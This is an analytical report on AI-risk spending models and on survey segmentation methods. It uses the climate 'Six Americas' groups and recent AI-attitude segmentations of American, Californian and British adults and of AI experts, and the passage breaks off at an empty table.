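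The willingness to pay in this calculation comes from the value that agencies put on a life, and nobody has offered to pay $100,000. It is also the value of removing the whole risk, so the sensible amount to spend depends on how well the spending works. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, therefore built a model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. They should keep shifting money towards safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in ordinary consumption. That gives

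s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, δ is the risk of extinction and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of the average American's consumption. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018. The best share to spend is then about 1.8% of the economy, or roughly $1,500 per American every year.

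His main scenario is more optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. It assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending the economy's entire output for one year would achieve half of that possible reduction. The table shows the best share of the economy to spend each year in this scenario and in variants that each change one assumption.

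| Assumption changed | Best share of the economy to spend |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future generations count to a modest degree | 29.5% |

Because nobody knows the right assumptions, Charles Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of the economy, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

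In the model, the best amount to spend on safety is zero when even the first dollar does too little good. This happens when three numbers multiply to less than one: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's entire output would eliminate, the number of years before the risk arrives, and the value of removing that risk, measured in years of output. In the main scenario these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product is 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk, about which experts disagree widely, and on how well safety spending works, which hardly anyone has measured.

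In the published comment *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) agreed that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubted that countries value their citizens' lives this way when everyone could die. She tested this on asteroids, which could also wipe out humanity. By her rough estimate, American spending on asteroid defence has permanently halved the risk of a devastating impact. Over ten years, this cuts each American's chance of dying in an impact by about 12 in a million, for a total cost of about $3 billion. For 340 million Americans, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Charles Jones's ten-year scenario.

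Spending was this low even though the public supported asteroid defence. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of adults wanted NASA to treat it as a top priority and only 9% rejected it. Pew asked people to rate each of NASA's goals separately, so they could call one a top priority without ranking the others lower. A survey on AI safety spending that states no cost could likewise find strong support while budgets stay small.

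She offers several explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. They may also find it hard to judge whether the government is spending enough on an unlikely disaster, especially for AI, because experts dispute the odds. Governments also have a reason to leave the spending to others, since other countries benefit without paying when one country prevents an extinction. A survey of voters could test the first two explanations but couldn't settle the third, which is about governments.

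Cost-benefit calculations such as Charles Jones's model estimate how much safety spending is worthwhile, but it takes a survey to find out whether voters would accept the cost. Spending 1% of the economy would cost about $850 a person each year, and a pollster could ask people whether they would vote for a tax of that amount. If only 15% said yes, the calculation might still be right, because people could underestimate the danger or doubt that the government would spend the money well. But a legislator would know that the programme might not survive the next election.

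A government can't use surveys to work out how much it should spend. Respondents don't know whether another billion dollars would halve the risk or do nothing, and the study of the oil ponds suggests they might offer the same amount either way. A rise from 50% to 60% in the share of respondents who say "too little" doesn't mean the budget should grow by a tenth, or by any other particular amount.

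Surveys could still improve the calculation, because some of its inputs are values that economists can't look up. The $10 million figure reflects how people weigh ordinary dangers, such as accidents at work, and may not apply to extinction. A pollster could ask people to choose between a programme that prevents a 1% chance of everyone dying and one that saves 1% of the population from certain death. Both programmes prevent the same expected number of deaths, so a clear preference for either would mean that adding up individual lives misstates what people care about.

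## How are respondents sorted into policy-relevant groups?

Suppose that in each of two countries, half of adults worry about AI, half want stricter rules for it and half would pay a tax to make it safer. In the first country, the same people say yes to all three questions. In the second, the answers are unrelated, so only one adult in eight says yes to all three. The result for each question would be the same in both countries, but a politician who wanted both the rules and the tax would have the support of half of adults in the first country and a quarter in the second.

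Researchers sort respondents into *segments*, groups of people who answer many survey questions in similar ways. Pollsters have begun to do this for AI, but the best-known example concerns climate change. Teams at Yale and George Mason University have sorted Americans into the same six segments since 2008.

### How latent class analysis works

*Latent class analysis* is a statistical model that infers unobserved groups, or classes, from patterns of answers and gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. The researcher's choice of survey questions largely determines which groups the model can find. If every question is about worry, the model can't identify a group that isn't worried but still wants regulation.

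The model assumes that a person's answers are independent of one another within a class. The table shows an invented survey with three yes-or-no questions and two classes.

| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 40% | 60% |
| Probability of being worried about AI | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability of wanting stricter rules | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability of accepting a tax for AI safety | 0.7 | 0.2 |

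Across the whole population, 54% are worried and 56% want stricter rules. If those answers were unrelated, 30% of people would say yes to both. The actual figure is 36%, because members of the first class tend to say yes to each question. Within that class, however, worried people are no more likely than the others to want stricter rules. Real answers rarely fit this pattern exactly. Two questions with similar wording can stay linked within a class, and the model may then include an extra class just to account for the link.

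In practice, nobody knows the numbers in the table beforehand. The software starts with a guess and uses it to work out how likely each respondent is to belong to each class. Take someone who is worried and wants stricter rules but rejects the tax. The chance of those answers is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 in the first class and 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.096 in the second. Multiplying by the class sizes gives 0.0864 and 0.0576, so the probability that this person belongs to the first class is

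0.0864 / (0.0864 + 0.0576) = 0.6

The software then counts the person as 0.6 of a member of the first class and 0.4 of a member of the second. It recalculates the class sizes and answer probabilities from everyone's fractions, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Sometimes it stops at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so researchers run it from many random starting guesses.

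Researchers also have to decide how many classes to use. More classes always fit the data at least as well, so they compare models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises complexity:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here L is the probability of the observed answers under the model, k is the number of quantities the model estimates and n is the number of respondents. A lower BIC is better. A third class in the invented survey would add four quantities (one class size and three answer probabilities). With 1,000 respondents, it would have to lower the second term by more than 27.6 to be worth adding. Three yes-or-no items can't support a third class, because they produce only eight patterns of answers and the two-class model already uses all the information in them, so real studies need more items.

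Another statistic, *entropy*, is usually scaled so that 1 means the model assigns every respondent to a single class with certainty and 0 means it gives every respondent an equal chance of belonging to each class. Researchers often hope for at least 0.8, and the invented survey scores only 0.49. Entropy is a poor guide to whether the number of classes is right, so researchers also check whether each class is interpretable and large enough to matter.

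Finally, they usually assign each person to the likeliest class.

| Worried, wants rules, accepts tax | Share of people | Probability of first class |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 21.6% | 0.93 |
| Yes, yes, no | 14.4% | 0.60 |
| Yes, no, yes | 7.2% | 0.70 |
| No, yes, yes | 5.6% | 0.40 |
| Yes, no, no | 10.8% | 0.20 |
| No, yes, no | 14.4% | 0.07 |
| No, no, yes | 5.6% | 0.10 |
| No, no, no | 20.4% | 0.01 |

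People with the first three patterns go into the first class, which therefore appears to contain 43% of the population instead of 40%. It includes 85% of its true members and 16% of everyone else. The person in the example counts as a full member, despite a 40% chance that this is wrong.

*K-means clustering*, a common alternative, puts each person in the group whose average answers are closest to their own, then recalculates the averages and repeats. It gives no probability of membership, and it relies on distances between answers, which make little sense for items whose options have no natural order.

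### Global Warming's Six Americas

*Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2011) uses latent class analysis to sort 2,164 American adults, surveyed in the fall of 2008, into groups. Respondents came from a standing panel recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. The survey took about 50 minutes, so the researchers split it into two questionnaires.

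It measured 306 variables, and the researchers used 36 of them to form the segments. Thirteen measured beliefs about global warming, nine measured how involved people were in the issue, nine covered behaviour such as contacting officials, and five concerned what society should do. The table gives average scores on three scales from 1 to 4. The 36 variables did not include the nine specific policies in the last column.

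| Segment | Share of adults | Worry | Thought given to the issue | Support for nine policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 18% | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.44 |
| Concerned | 33% | 3.08 | 2.75 | 3.09 |
| Cautious | 19% | 2.44 | 2.22 | 2.80 |
| Disengaged | 12% | 2.31 | 1.71 | 2.68 |
| Doubtful | 11% | 1.56 | 2.19 | 2.39 |
| Dismissive | 7% | 1.12 | 2.82 | 2.00 |

The Alarmed were convinced that global warming was happening and urgent, and many had changed what they bought because of it. The Concerned agreed but did less. The Cautious were less sure and felt no urgency, while the Disengaged had hardly thought about it and were the most likely to answer "don't know". The Doubtful were evenly split between "yes", "no" and "don't know" on whether warming was happening, and most of the Dismissive were sure it wasn't.

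A legislator can use these segments to see where agreement is possible. Even the Dismissive leaned towards funding more research into renewable energy, averaging 2.96 on a scale with a midpoint of 2.5. The segments were much more divided over a treaty to cut American emissions by 90% by 2050, with averages ranging from 3.51 among the Alarmed to 1.49 among the Dismissive. Raising the petrol tax by 25 cents a gallon and returning the money through lower income taxes averaged only 2.50 among the Alarmed, so no segment strongly supported it.

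Segment membership accounted for 41% of the variation in support for the nine policies, compared with 12% for political ideology and 1% for demographic traits such as age and income. This comparison somewhat favors the segments, because five of the variables used to define them already measured what people wanted society to do about global warming.

Few surveys have room for 36 items. Maibach and colleagues also made a 15-item version, which put 84% of respondents in the right segment. Chryst, Marlon and colleagues (2018), in *Six Americas short survey*, reduced the questionnaire to four questions using 14 national surveys from 2008 to 2016. The questions ask how worried people are about global warming, how important it is to them, and how much they think it will harm them personally and future generations. The researchers built the tool on 11 of the surveys and tested it on the other three.

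The tool correctly classified roughly three in four people whose answers the researchers had not used to build it, ranging from 70% of the Doubtful to 87% of the Dismissive. The paper also reports an average accuracy of 91%, but that figure counts every segment correctly ruled out as a success. Most mistakes were small. For example, about a quarter of the Alarmed were classified as Concerned, and almost none were placed in a more distant segment.

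The labels are less stable when the same person answers twice. Chryst and colleagues gave the four questions to 241 people two or three weeks apart, and the correlation between their first and second segments was 0.66. Only 45% of the Dismissive kept their label and a quarter were labeled Concerned the second time, though the sample probably included only about 20 Dismissive people. It seems unlikely that many of them changed their minds so completely in three weeks. The tool is therefore better at estimating the size of a segment than at classifying individuals, because mistakes partly cancel out across a group.

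An even shorter method is to let people place themselves in one of the six groups. Chryst and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Janet Swim and Nathaniel Geiger in which this single question was about as stable over time as the four questions but matched the full questionnaire's results less closely.

### How the segments have changed

The Alarmed segment shrank, grew sharply to a peak, and then fell. Inside Climate News' *Number of Americans ‘Alarmed’ by Climate Change Rises in Latest Poll* reports an early part of the growth, and Grist's *New polling on climate change* covers the April 2020 survey. *Global Warming’s Six Americas, December 2022*, by Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, reports the peak and the fall. The next two waves are in *Global Warming’s Six Americas, Fall 2023*, by the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, and *Global Warming’s Six Americas,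 Fall 2024*, by Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal.

| Wave | Alarmed | Alarmed or Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2008 | 18% | 51% |
| 2013 | 15% | 40% |
| 2014 | 15% | 47% |
| 2015 | 11% to 12% | – |
| 2016 | 17% | – |
| April 2020 | 26% | – |
| September 2021 | 33% | – |
| December 2022 | 26% | 53% |
| October 2023 | 28% | 56% |
| Fall 2024 | 26% | 54% |

The average margin of error is about three points per wave, so a change between two waves has to be a little over four points to be statistically significant. The seven-point drop after September 2021 is significant, but the small changes since then are not.

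Measured growth depends heavily on the starting year. The 2023 report put the ten-year growth of the Alarmed and Concerned together at 16 points, and the 2024 report put it at seven. Opinion had barely changed between the two reports. Most of the difference came from the starting point, which was 40% in 2013 and 47% in 2014.

The two segments together have grown by only three points since 2008, but many more of their members are now Alarmed. By October 2023, the Disengaged had fallen from 12% to 6% and the Dismissive had grown from 7% to 11%. These comparisons are only approximate, because the 2008 figures come from the full latent class analysis and the 2023 figures come from the four questions.

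Segment sizes can also change quickly. Between fall 2008 and late 2009, the Alarmed shrank sharply and the Dismissive grew, and both partly recovered by mid-2010. Maibach and colleagues suspected the recession, campaigns against climate policy and news coverage of climate scientists' leaked emails. They had good evidence that the method wasn't erratic, because two national surveys less than a month apart gave segment sizes within three percentage points of each other.

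### Keeping the groups comparable

The Six Americas team could make these comparisons because it kept using the six segments defined by the 2008 data. It assigns each new respondent to the original segment that best fits their answers. But this fixed rule can't reveal a new group. If many Americans came to accept that the climate was warming but thought it was too late to act, the rule would still put them in one of the old segments.

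Researchers can instead form new groups for each survey. Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026) describes the ninth edition of a political typology that began in 1987. Pew asked 10,357 adults 30 questions about their values and used cluster analysis to sort them into nine groups. The new groups reflect current American politics, but because they are formed anew in each edition, a difference in size between similar groups can't be treated as a change in opinion. It would make sense for AI surveys to track trends with a fixed rule and re-estimate the groups every few waves to check whether they still describe the public.

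Researchers can also apply groups from one survey to another conducted at about the same time. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life* (2026) forms four groups from 5,393 people's answers to 19 questions about civic life. It then assigns 5,195 people in a different survey to the groups they most resembled, so the groups could be compared on questions the first survey hadn't asked.

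A fixed rule works only if people's answers keep the same meaning. Suppose it becomes normal to say you worry about AI, and the chance that someone in the second class of the invented survey answers "yes" to the worry question rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Nobody has changed class, but the rule now puts 49% of people in the first class instead of 43%.

*Measurement invariance* means that an item or segment has the same meaning in different waves or populations. To test it, researchers fit two versions of the model to both waves at once. One version lets the class sizes change but keeps the answer probabilities the same, while the other lets both change. In the invented survey, the looser version has six more quantities to estimate. With 1,000 people in each wave, it has to lower the second term of the BIC by more than about 46 to be the better model. If it does, the researchers look for the items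 whose answer probabilities have changed and let only those vary between waves.

Even when meanings stay the same, mistakes in classification make a real change look smaller. Suppose a rule correctly identifies 85% of a group's true members but also includes 10% of everyone else. The measured share is then

0.85 × true share + 0.10 × (1 − true share)

If the group really grows from 20% to 30%, it will seem to grow from 25% to 32.5%. The starting level is too high because non-members outnumber members, so even a low error rate misclassifies many of them as members. The change is too small because each person who joins the group raises the expected count by only 0.75. A pollster would need nearly twice as many respondents to detect this change as reliably as with a perfect rule.

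Sorting people with the four climate questions also understates movement between groups. In Chryst and colleagues' test data, the tool labelled 73% of the Alarmed and 9% of the Concerned as Alarmed. If 10% of Americans moved from Concerned to Alarmed, the measured Alarmed share would therefore rise by only about 6.4 points. Researchers who know the error rates can correct for them, but the correction magnifies sampling error and is inaccurate if the error rates change between waves.

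In a panel, some people also seem to switch groups when they haven't, because they were misclassified or ticked the wrong box. *Latent transition analysis*, an extension of latent class analysis, allows for answers that vary by chance when estimating the probability of moving from each class to every other one. Its estimates can still mislead if people repeat the same mistaken answer in every wave, because those answers look the same as a stable opinion.

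### Are there really six groups?

The six groups may be slices of a single scale from worried to unworried. Both worry and support for the nine policies fall steadily from the Alarmed to the Dismissive. When Maibach and colleagues tested how well the segments predicted policy support, they coded them as a single number from 1 to 6, so the test shows that position on the scale predicts support, but not that the groups differ in kind. Latent class analysis can't settle the question by itself, because it would divide opinion into classes even if opinion varied smoothly along one line, and a larger sample would support more classes.

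Chryst and colleagues reply that the segments combine two dimensions, acceptance of climate science and involvement in the issue. The Dismissive are the least worried about global warming, but they think about it roughly as much as the Concerned do and were almost as unwilling as the Alarmed to change their opinion.

This reply is only partly convincing. In the 2008 survey, respondents at the two ends of the scale had thought about the issue most, and those in the middle had thought about it least. Involvement could therefore mostly reflect how extreme someone's opinion is, which a single scale already captures. The Disengaged are the best candidates for a separate group, because they were almost as worried as the Cautious but had thought about the issue much less and often had no answer. The other five groups may well be slices of that single scale. Researchers could test this by fitting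 a model with one continuous scale to the same answers and comparing its BIC with that of the six-class model.

If the groups only divide up a continuous range of worry, a pollster who just wants to know whether worry is rising should track the average level, because a Concerned person who becomes slightly more worried raises the average but usually stays in the same group. The groups are still useful for showing which opinions people hold together and for finding people who have no opinion yet.

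The number of groups was also partly a choice. Maibach and colleagues considered only five, six or seven, to keep the results practical. Seven groups had a better BIC than six, by 365, but they called this difference small and chose six because those segments were easier to interpret. A common rule of thumb treats a difference of ten as very strong evidence for the better model, regardless of the size of the BIC itself, which here was over 132,000. Eight groups might have had a better BIC still, but the researchers did not try it.

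Running each model from 5,000 sets of random starting values produced the same solution again, so the six segments weren't an accident of the starting values. That doesn't show that a different sample or set of questions would also produce six. Chryst and colleagues mention one Australian study that found four segments and another that found six. Researchers found five segments in Germany, none of them dismissive, and three in Singapore.

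Pew's researchers also use judgement. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix B typology group creation and analysis* (2026), they compared different numbers of groups and looked for ones that were cohesive, distinct, meaningful and large enough to analyse. This is a sensible way to build a useful tool, but it makes the number of groups partly the researchers' choice, so "there are six kinds of American" is not a finding in the same sense as "26% of Americans are Alarmed under this rule".

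Labels can also make a temporary set of opinions sound like a type of person. George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Global Warming's Six Americas* likens the four-question survey to "a quick personality quiz". Personalities don't usually change much in 15 months, but the Alarmed segment shrank by about a fifth between September 2021 and December 2022. A label also hides differences within a group. In 2008, about one in five of the Concerned did not agree that humans were causing global warming.

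The researchers don't treat the groups as fixed, since they publish changes in segment size and describe the Doubtful as open to learning more. They also suggest energy-saving campaigns for the Dismissive, who are willing to save energy for reasons other than the climate. Users who see only the labels are more likely to misjudge the groups. For example, a campaigner might assume the Dismissive oppose everything and overlook their willingness to save energy.

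### Do messages for each segment work better?

Campaigners use segments mainly to send different messages to different people. Chryst and colleagues write that people find tailored information more credible and are more likely to read and remember it. They cite a 2007 review by Seth Noar and colleagues, which combined 57 experiments on printed health advice. Tailored material changed behaviour more than the alternatives did, but the effect was small, with an average correlation of about 0.07. The material was also usually tailored to each person's own answers, which is more precise than writing for a whole segment.

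They also cite a 2012 study in which Teresa Myers and colleagues randomly gave Americans an article that presented climate change as an environmental, public health or national security problem. The health article was the most likely to produce hopeful reactions across the climate segments, which suggests one good message can work for nearly everyone. The security article seemed to anger some of the Doubtful and Dismissive, so segments may be more useful for spotting a message that backfires than for writing a separate message for each of the six segments.

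In their 2024 report, Leiserowitz and colleagues recommend different content for different segments. The Alarmed and Concerned most want to know about solutions, while the Cautious and Doubtful want to know about causes and evidence. This shows what people are curious about, but people aren't always persuaded by the facts they ask for.

The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues also gives some reason to doubt the value of tailoring messages about AI, because warnings about existential risk came last in every demographic group. Attitude segments might differ more than demographic groups do. Researchers could test this by sending a random half of each segment its own message and the other half the single message that works best overall. Detecting a five-point difference in support within a segment would take about 3,100 of its members. If the segment made up 11% of the public, like the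 Doubtful in 2008, researchers would need to survey about 28,000 people, unless they first used a short questionnaire to find members. With a questionnaire as accurate as the four climate questions, about a quarter of people would still get a message meant for a different segment.

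## Which groups appear when the questions are about AI?

At least eight studies have sorted the public by their views of AI, finding between two and seven groups. The three best-documented studies all found a large, very worried group, but their estimates of how many people are enthusiastic differ. No team appears to have repeated its segmentation using the same rule, so nobody can yet say whether any of these groups is growing.

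### Americans before ChatGPT

*Whose AI?* (Bao, Krause and colleagues, 2022) used latent class analysis to group 2,700 Americans from a nationally representative survey by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) dates that survey to 2020 and gives the size of each group.

| Segment | Share | View of AI |
|---|---|---|
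| Negative | 33.3% | Risks outweigh benefits |
| Ambivalent | 28.5% | High risks and high benefits |
| Tepid | 24.0% | Slightly more benefits than risks |
| Ambiguous | 7.5% | Moderate risks and moderate benefits |
| Indifferent | 6.6% | Low risks and low benefits |

The ambivalent, ambiguous and indifferent groups together made up 43% of the public. People in all three could give the middle answer to a single question about risks and benefits, even though ambivalent people have strong reasons to care how governments regulate AI and indifferent people have almost none.

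Fewer people give the middle answer to Pew's question about concern and excitement now than in 2021. Repeating Bao and colleagues' survey could show which of the three groups has shrunk.

The people in these groups had never used ChatGPT. When they rated AI's benefits in 2020, they were probably thinking of voice assistants or self-driving cars. Bao and colleagues also found little difference between demographic groups and called attitudes "not overtly politicized", which may no longer be true.

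### Four groups in a Pew survey

Rafe and colleagues applied the same method to answers that 5,255 members of Pew's standing survey panel gave from 12 to 18 August 2024. Six of the nine items asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and lost jobs. The other three asked whether people were more excited or more concerned, whether they trusted AI with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone too far or not far enough.

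| Segment | Share | Usual answer on the six concerns | Distrust AI with important decisions | Regulation has not gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | None; about half "not too" or "not at all" concerned | – | Views divided |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat" concerned | 46% | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very" concerned | 68% | 65% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely" concerned | 79% | 67% |

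The name "AI Ambivalent" is misleading. Bao and colleagues' ambivalent group saw high risks and high benefits, but the "AI Ambivalent" group is the least concerned of the four, and 44% of its members are more excited than concerned. Pew's nine items include no separate rating of benefits, so they can't be used to identify people who expect both high risks and high benefits.

The results fit a single scale of concern rather well, although Rafe and colleagues argue that the four groups differ in kind. In three of the groups, most people usually answered "somewhat", "very" and "extremely" respectively, and distrust of AI rises in the same order. The model assumes that answers are unrelated within a group, but 26 of the 36 pairs of items were still linked. The researchers attribute this to items sharing the same answer format, but only 18 pairs share a format, so at least eight of the links need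 another explanation.

The Extreme Alarm group may also include people who choose the strongest option on any scale. Its members rated all six driving hazards in the survey, such as speeding and phone use, as more serious than the other groups did, and they reported the most road rage. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to worldviews that make people more or less fearful of hazards in general, but a habit of giving strong answers would produce much the same pattern.

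The number of groups was partly a judgement too. The BIC was still improving at seven groups, the most the researchers tried. They rejected the five-group model because its smallest group would have held only 1.5% of the sample.

Demographic traits and politics are poor predictors of which group someone belongs to. Together they improved the fit of the researchers' prediction model by only 2.5%. The clearest differences were in the odds of belonging to a given group rather than to the Concerned Pragmatists:

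- Men had about twice women's odds of being AI Ambivalent.
- People aged 65 and over had half the odds of those aged 30 to 49 of being AI Ambivalent, and 30% lower odds of being in Extreme Alarm.
- Black Americans had 40% higher odds than white Americans of being in Extreme Alarm.
- Independents had about twice Democrats' odds of being Moderate Skeptics.

Republicans had 20% higher odds than Democrats of being in the Extreme Alarm group, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Within the same party, conservatives had slightly lower odds of being in the group than liberals.

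This segmentation has serious limits as a measure of views on frontier AI. Pew wrote the items to track general opinion, and none of them mentions extinction, loss of human control or safety spending. Someone in the Extreme Alarm group may be extremely worried about scams and privacy but may never have thought about a catastrophe.

The groups also depend on which items are included. Leaving out one item changed a group's share by up to 8.5 points, more than most real changes between waves. Rafe and colleagues judged the groups similar enough among Republicans and Democrats, with an average similarity score of 0.96 against a required 0.85. But the lowest score was 0.79, so at least one group probably differs between the parties.

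### Mindsets in California and Britain

In spring 2025, the research firm Diffusion and the pollster Lake Research Partners surveyed 1,400 Californian adults for the advocacy group TechEquity. TechEquity's report, *California AI Compass* (2025), also draws on focus groups with 21 people. The researchers identified five "mindsets", including Market Optimists (14%) and Hopeful Regulators (23%), according to Diffusion's own account of the study, also titled *California AI Compass*. In *Mapping California's AI Tribes*, published by Tech Policy Press, the researchers wrote that attitudes didn't closely follow party, age or income.

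Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports six mindsets among UK adults, identified by latent class analysis. The groups are based on concern, excitement, trust, the perceived pace of AI and beliefs about who gains from it. Diffusion surveyed 2,911 adults from YouGov's online pool between 27 November and 19 December 2025.

| Mindset | Share | Concerned about AI's future | Have used AI | Trust the government to control AI |
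|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 27% | 81% | 41% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 46% | 83% | 38% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% | 82% | 10% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 62% | 44% | – |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% | 52% | 3% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% | 31% | – |

These groups seem less like points on a single scale than Rafe and colleagues' groups do. Pragmatic Sceptics and Disengaged Traditionalists are almost equally concerned, but most Sceptics have used AI and most Traditionalists haven't. Experience with AI doesn't determine concern, since more than 80% have used it in three of the groups, yet the share who are concerned ranges from 27% to 81% across those three.

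Diffusion argues that attitudes to AI cut across party lines. The Alarmed Populists fit this claim, splitting between the Greens (28%) and the right-wing party Reform UK (25%), but other groups fit it less well. Among Pragmatic Sceptics, 40% intended to vote Green (16% nationally), and among Disengaged Traditionalists, 40% intended to vote Reform (23% nationally).

The report advises campaigners to approach each mindset differently, but its own message test only partly supports this. Respondents moved a slider to rate five messages as they heard them. A message about protecting creators' copyright scored best overall and was the only one to rise above 83 out of 100 among both Pragmatic Sceptics and Alarmed Populists. Pragmatic Sceptics are highly educated and use AI heavily, while Alarmed Populists are older and about half have never used it. Market Optimists preferred the industry's message,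 and none of the five worked well on the Uncertain Middle.

The sizes of the Californian and British groups aren't comparable. Diffusion fitted a new model to the British data and split the Californian "Disengaged" group in two. Hopeful Regulators made up 23% of Californians and 13% of UK adults, but some of that gap may come from differences in the models' group boundaries.

### Segments for campaigns and companies

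Other segmentations serve narrower purposes. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) uses a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe to describe the five groups closest to taking civic action on AI. This is what a campaigner looking for volunteers needs, but a government that wants to know what everyone thinks also needs data on the people who won't act.

YouGov's *How do Americans actually feel about AI?* divides Americans into three consumer groups by their attitudes to AI and their understanding and use of it: AI optimists (37%), "AI abstainers" (34%) and the "AI ignorant" (29%). The optimists' share is more than twice that of Diffusion's Market Optimists in either place. Much of the difference may arise because YouGov has only three groups, with no separate one for people who like using AI but want strict rules for it. The consultancy EY found seven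 groups in Australia, ranging from highly engaged to deeply sceptical.

The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), which had reached its third wave by August 2025, reports two segments from a factor analysis. Factor analysis normally groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. Two groups of questions don't necessarily correspond to two kinds of people, because the same person can score high on both.

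### Two camps among experts

In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. They disagreed more about how AI will behave than about whether risk matters, since 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

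Surveys of the public could usefully ask whether AI is controllable, a question from the expert survey that none of Pew's nine items covers. Testing the clusters would require a larger sample. If the 111 experts split evenly, the two halves would have to differ by about 19 points on any other question for the difference to be statistically significant. The two clusters could also be ends of a continuous range of opinion.

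### Which groups recur?

The table matches the groups that seem most alike in the three best-documented studies of the public.

| Type of group | Bao and colleagues, US, 2020 | Rafe and colleagues, US, 2024 | Diffusion, UK, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most worried | Negative, 33.3% | Extreme Alarm, 29.1% | Alarmed Populists, 19.5% |
| Most favourable | Tepid, 24.0% | AI Ambivalent, 10.6% | Market Optimists, 16.3% |
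| Mixed | Ambivalent, 28.5%; Ambiguous, 7.5% | – | Hopeful Regulators, 12.8% |
| Little interest or no firm view | Indifferent, 6.6% | – | Disengaged Traditionalists, 24.1%; Uncertain Middle, 11.1% |

A very worried group appears every time, but its size can't be compared across the table's columns. Bao and colleagues' negative group saw more risk than benefit, which is a much weaker condition than being "extremely" concerned about nearly everything. So the table doesn't show that alarm has fallen since 2020, and it can't show a loss of enthusiasm either.

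Groups are missing from the middle column because of the choice of items. Six of the nine items measured concern, so the model mostly sorted people by how concerned they were. Bao and colleagues asked about risk and benefit separately and found that 35% of Americans rated both high or both low, which hardly anyone would do if risk and benefit were opposite ends of one scale. Eom and colleagues' separate ratings of risk and benefit also suggest that the two are not opposites.

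The best reading is that risk and benefit are separate dimensions, but the evidence could partly reflect how people answer surveys. People who agree with almost everything will rate both high, and people who rush may rate both low. Researchers could check for this by wording half the items so that agreement means less risk or less benefit. If the ambivalent group, which rates both high, then shrank sharply, many of its members had probably just been agreeing with whatever they were asked.

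The British Hopeful Regulators are harder to interpret because they are almost evenly split, with 42% excited and 46% concerned. They could be people with mixed feelings who had to pick a side, or the group could combine excited people and concerned people who agree on other questions. Asking respondents to rate their excitement and concern separately would show which explanation is right.

### Do the groups differ on regulation more than parties do?

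Rafe and colleagues found that the share who said regulation hadn't gone far enough was 23 percentage points higher in the Extreme Alarm group than among Moderate Skeptics. That gap is about as large as the biggest gaps between Democrats and Republicans in American polls. But some of it results from how the groups were defined, which was based partly on answers to the regulation question.

Extremely concerned respondents were about as likely as very concerned ones to want regulation to go further (67% of the Extreme Alarm group and 65% of Concerned Pragmatists). In general, views on regulation were only loosely associated with the six concerns. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), these associations ranged from 0.09 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 to 0.45 among the concerns themselves.

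In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) found a similar separation for benefits. They surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021 about AI in general and six uses of it, including medical diagnosis and weapons. In their statistical model, seeing more benefit made people more supportive of using AI but didn't drive their views on governing it. Cultural values, such as individualism and distrust of technology, were important for attitudes to AI. The model assumed that these values shape opinions of AI, not the reverse, which is reasonable but untested. Grouping people only by perceived risk and benefit may therefore reveal little about who wants regulation.

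In Britain, the mindsets differ mainly in how strongly they want regulation. Overall, 85% of UK adults want stronger laws to make AI safe, rising to about 95% among Pragmatic Sceptics and Alarmed Populists. The other four groups must average about 79%, roughly 16 points lower. By comparison, support was 86% among white British respondents and 79% among ethnic minorities. Diffusion concludes that mindsets predict policy views more reliably than any single demographic trait. That may be right, but a fair comparison with party and age would form the groups without any questions close to regulation, then measure how much of the variation in support is explained by mindset, party and age.

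### What would a tracker need?

Diffusion's work comes closest to a repeated segmentation. Diffusion describes a statewide Californian survey that uses the same segmentation approach as its British and earlier Californian studies, but the rule for assigning people to groups may differ between them.

A tracker would first need stable questions on risk, benefit, regulation and spending. The table gives one possible question for each topic, but a real questionnaire would need about three per topic.

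| Subject | Possible item |
|---|---|
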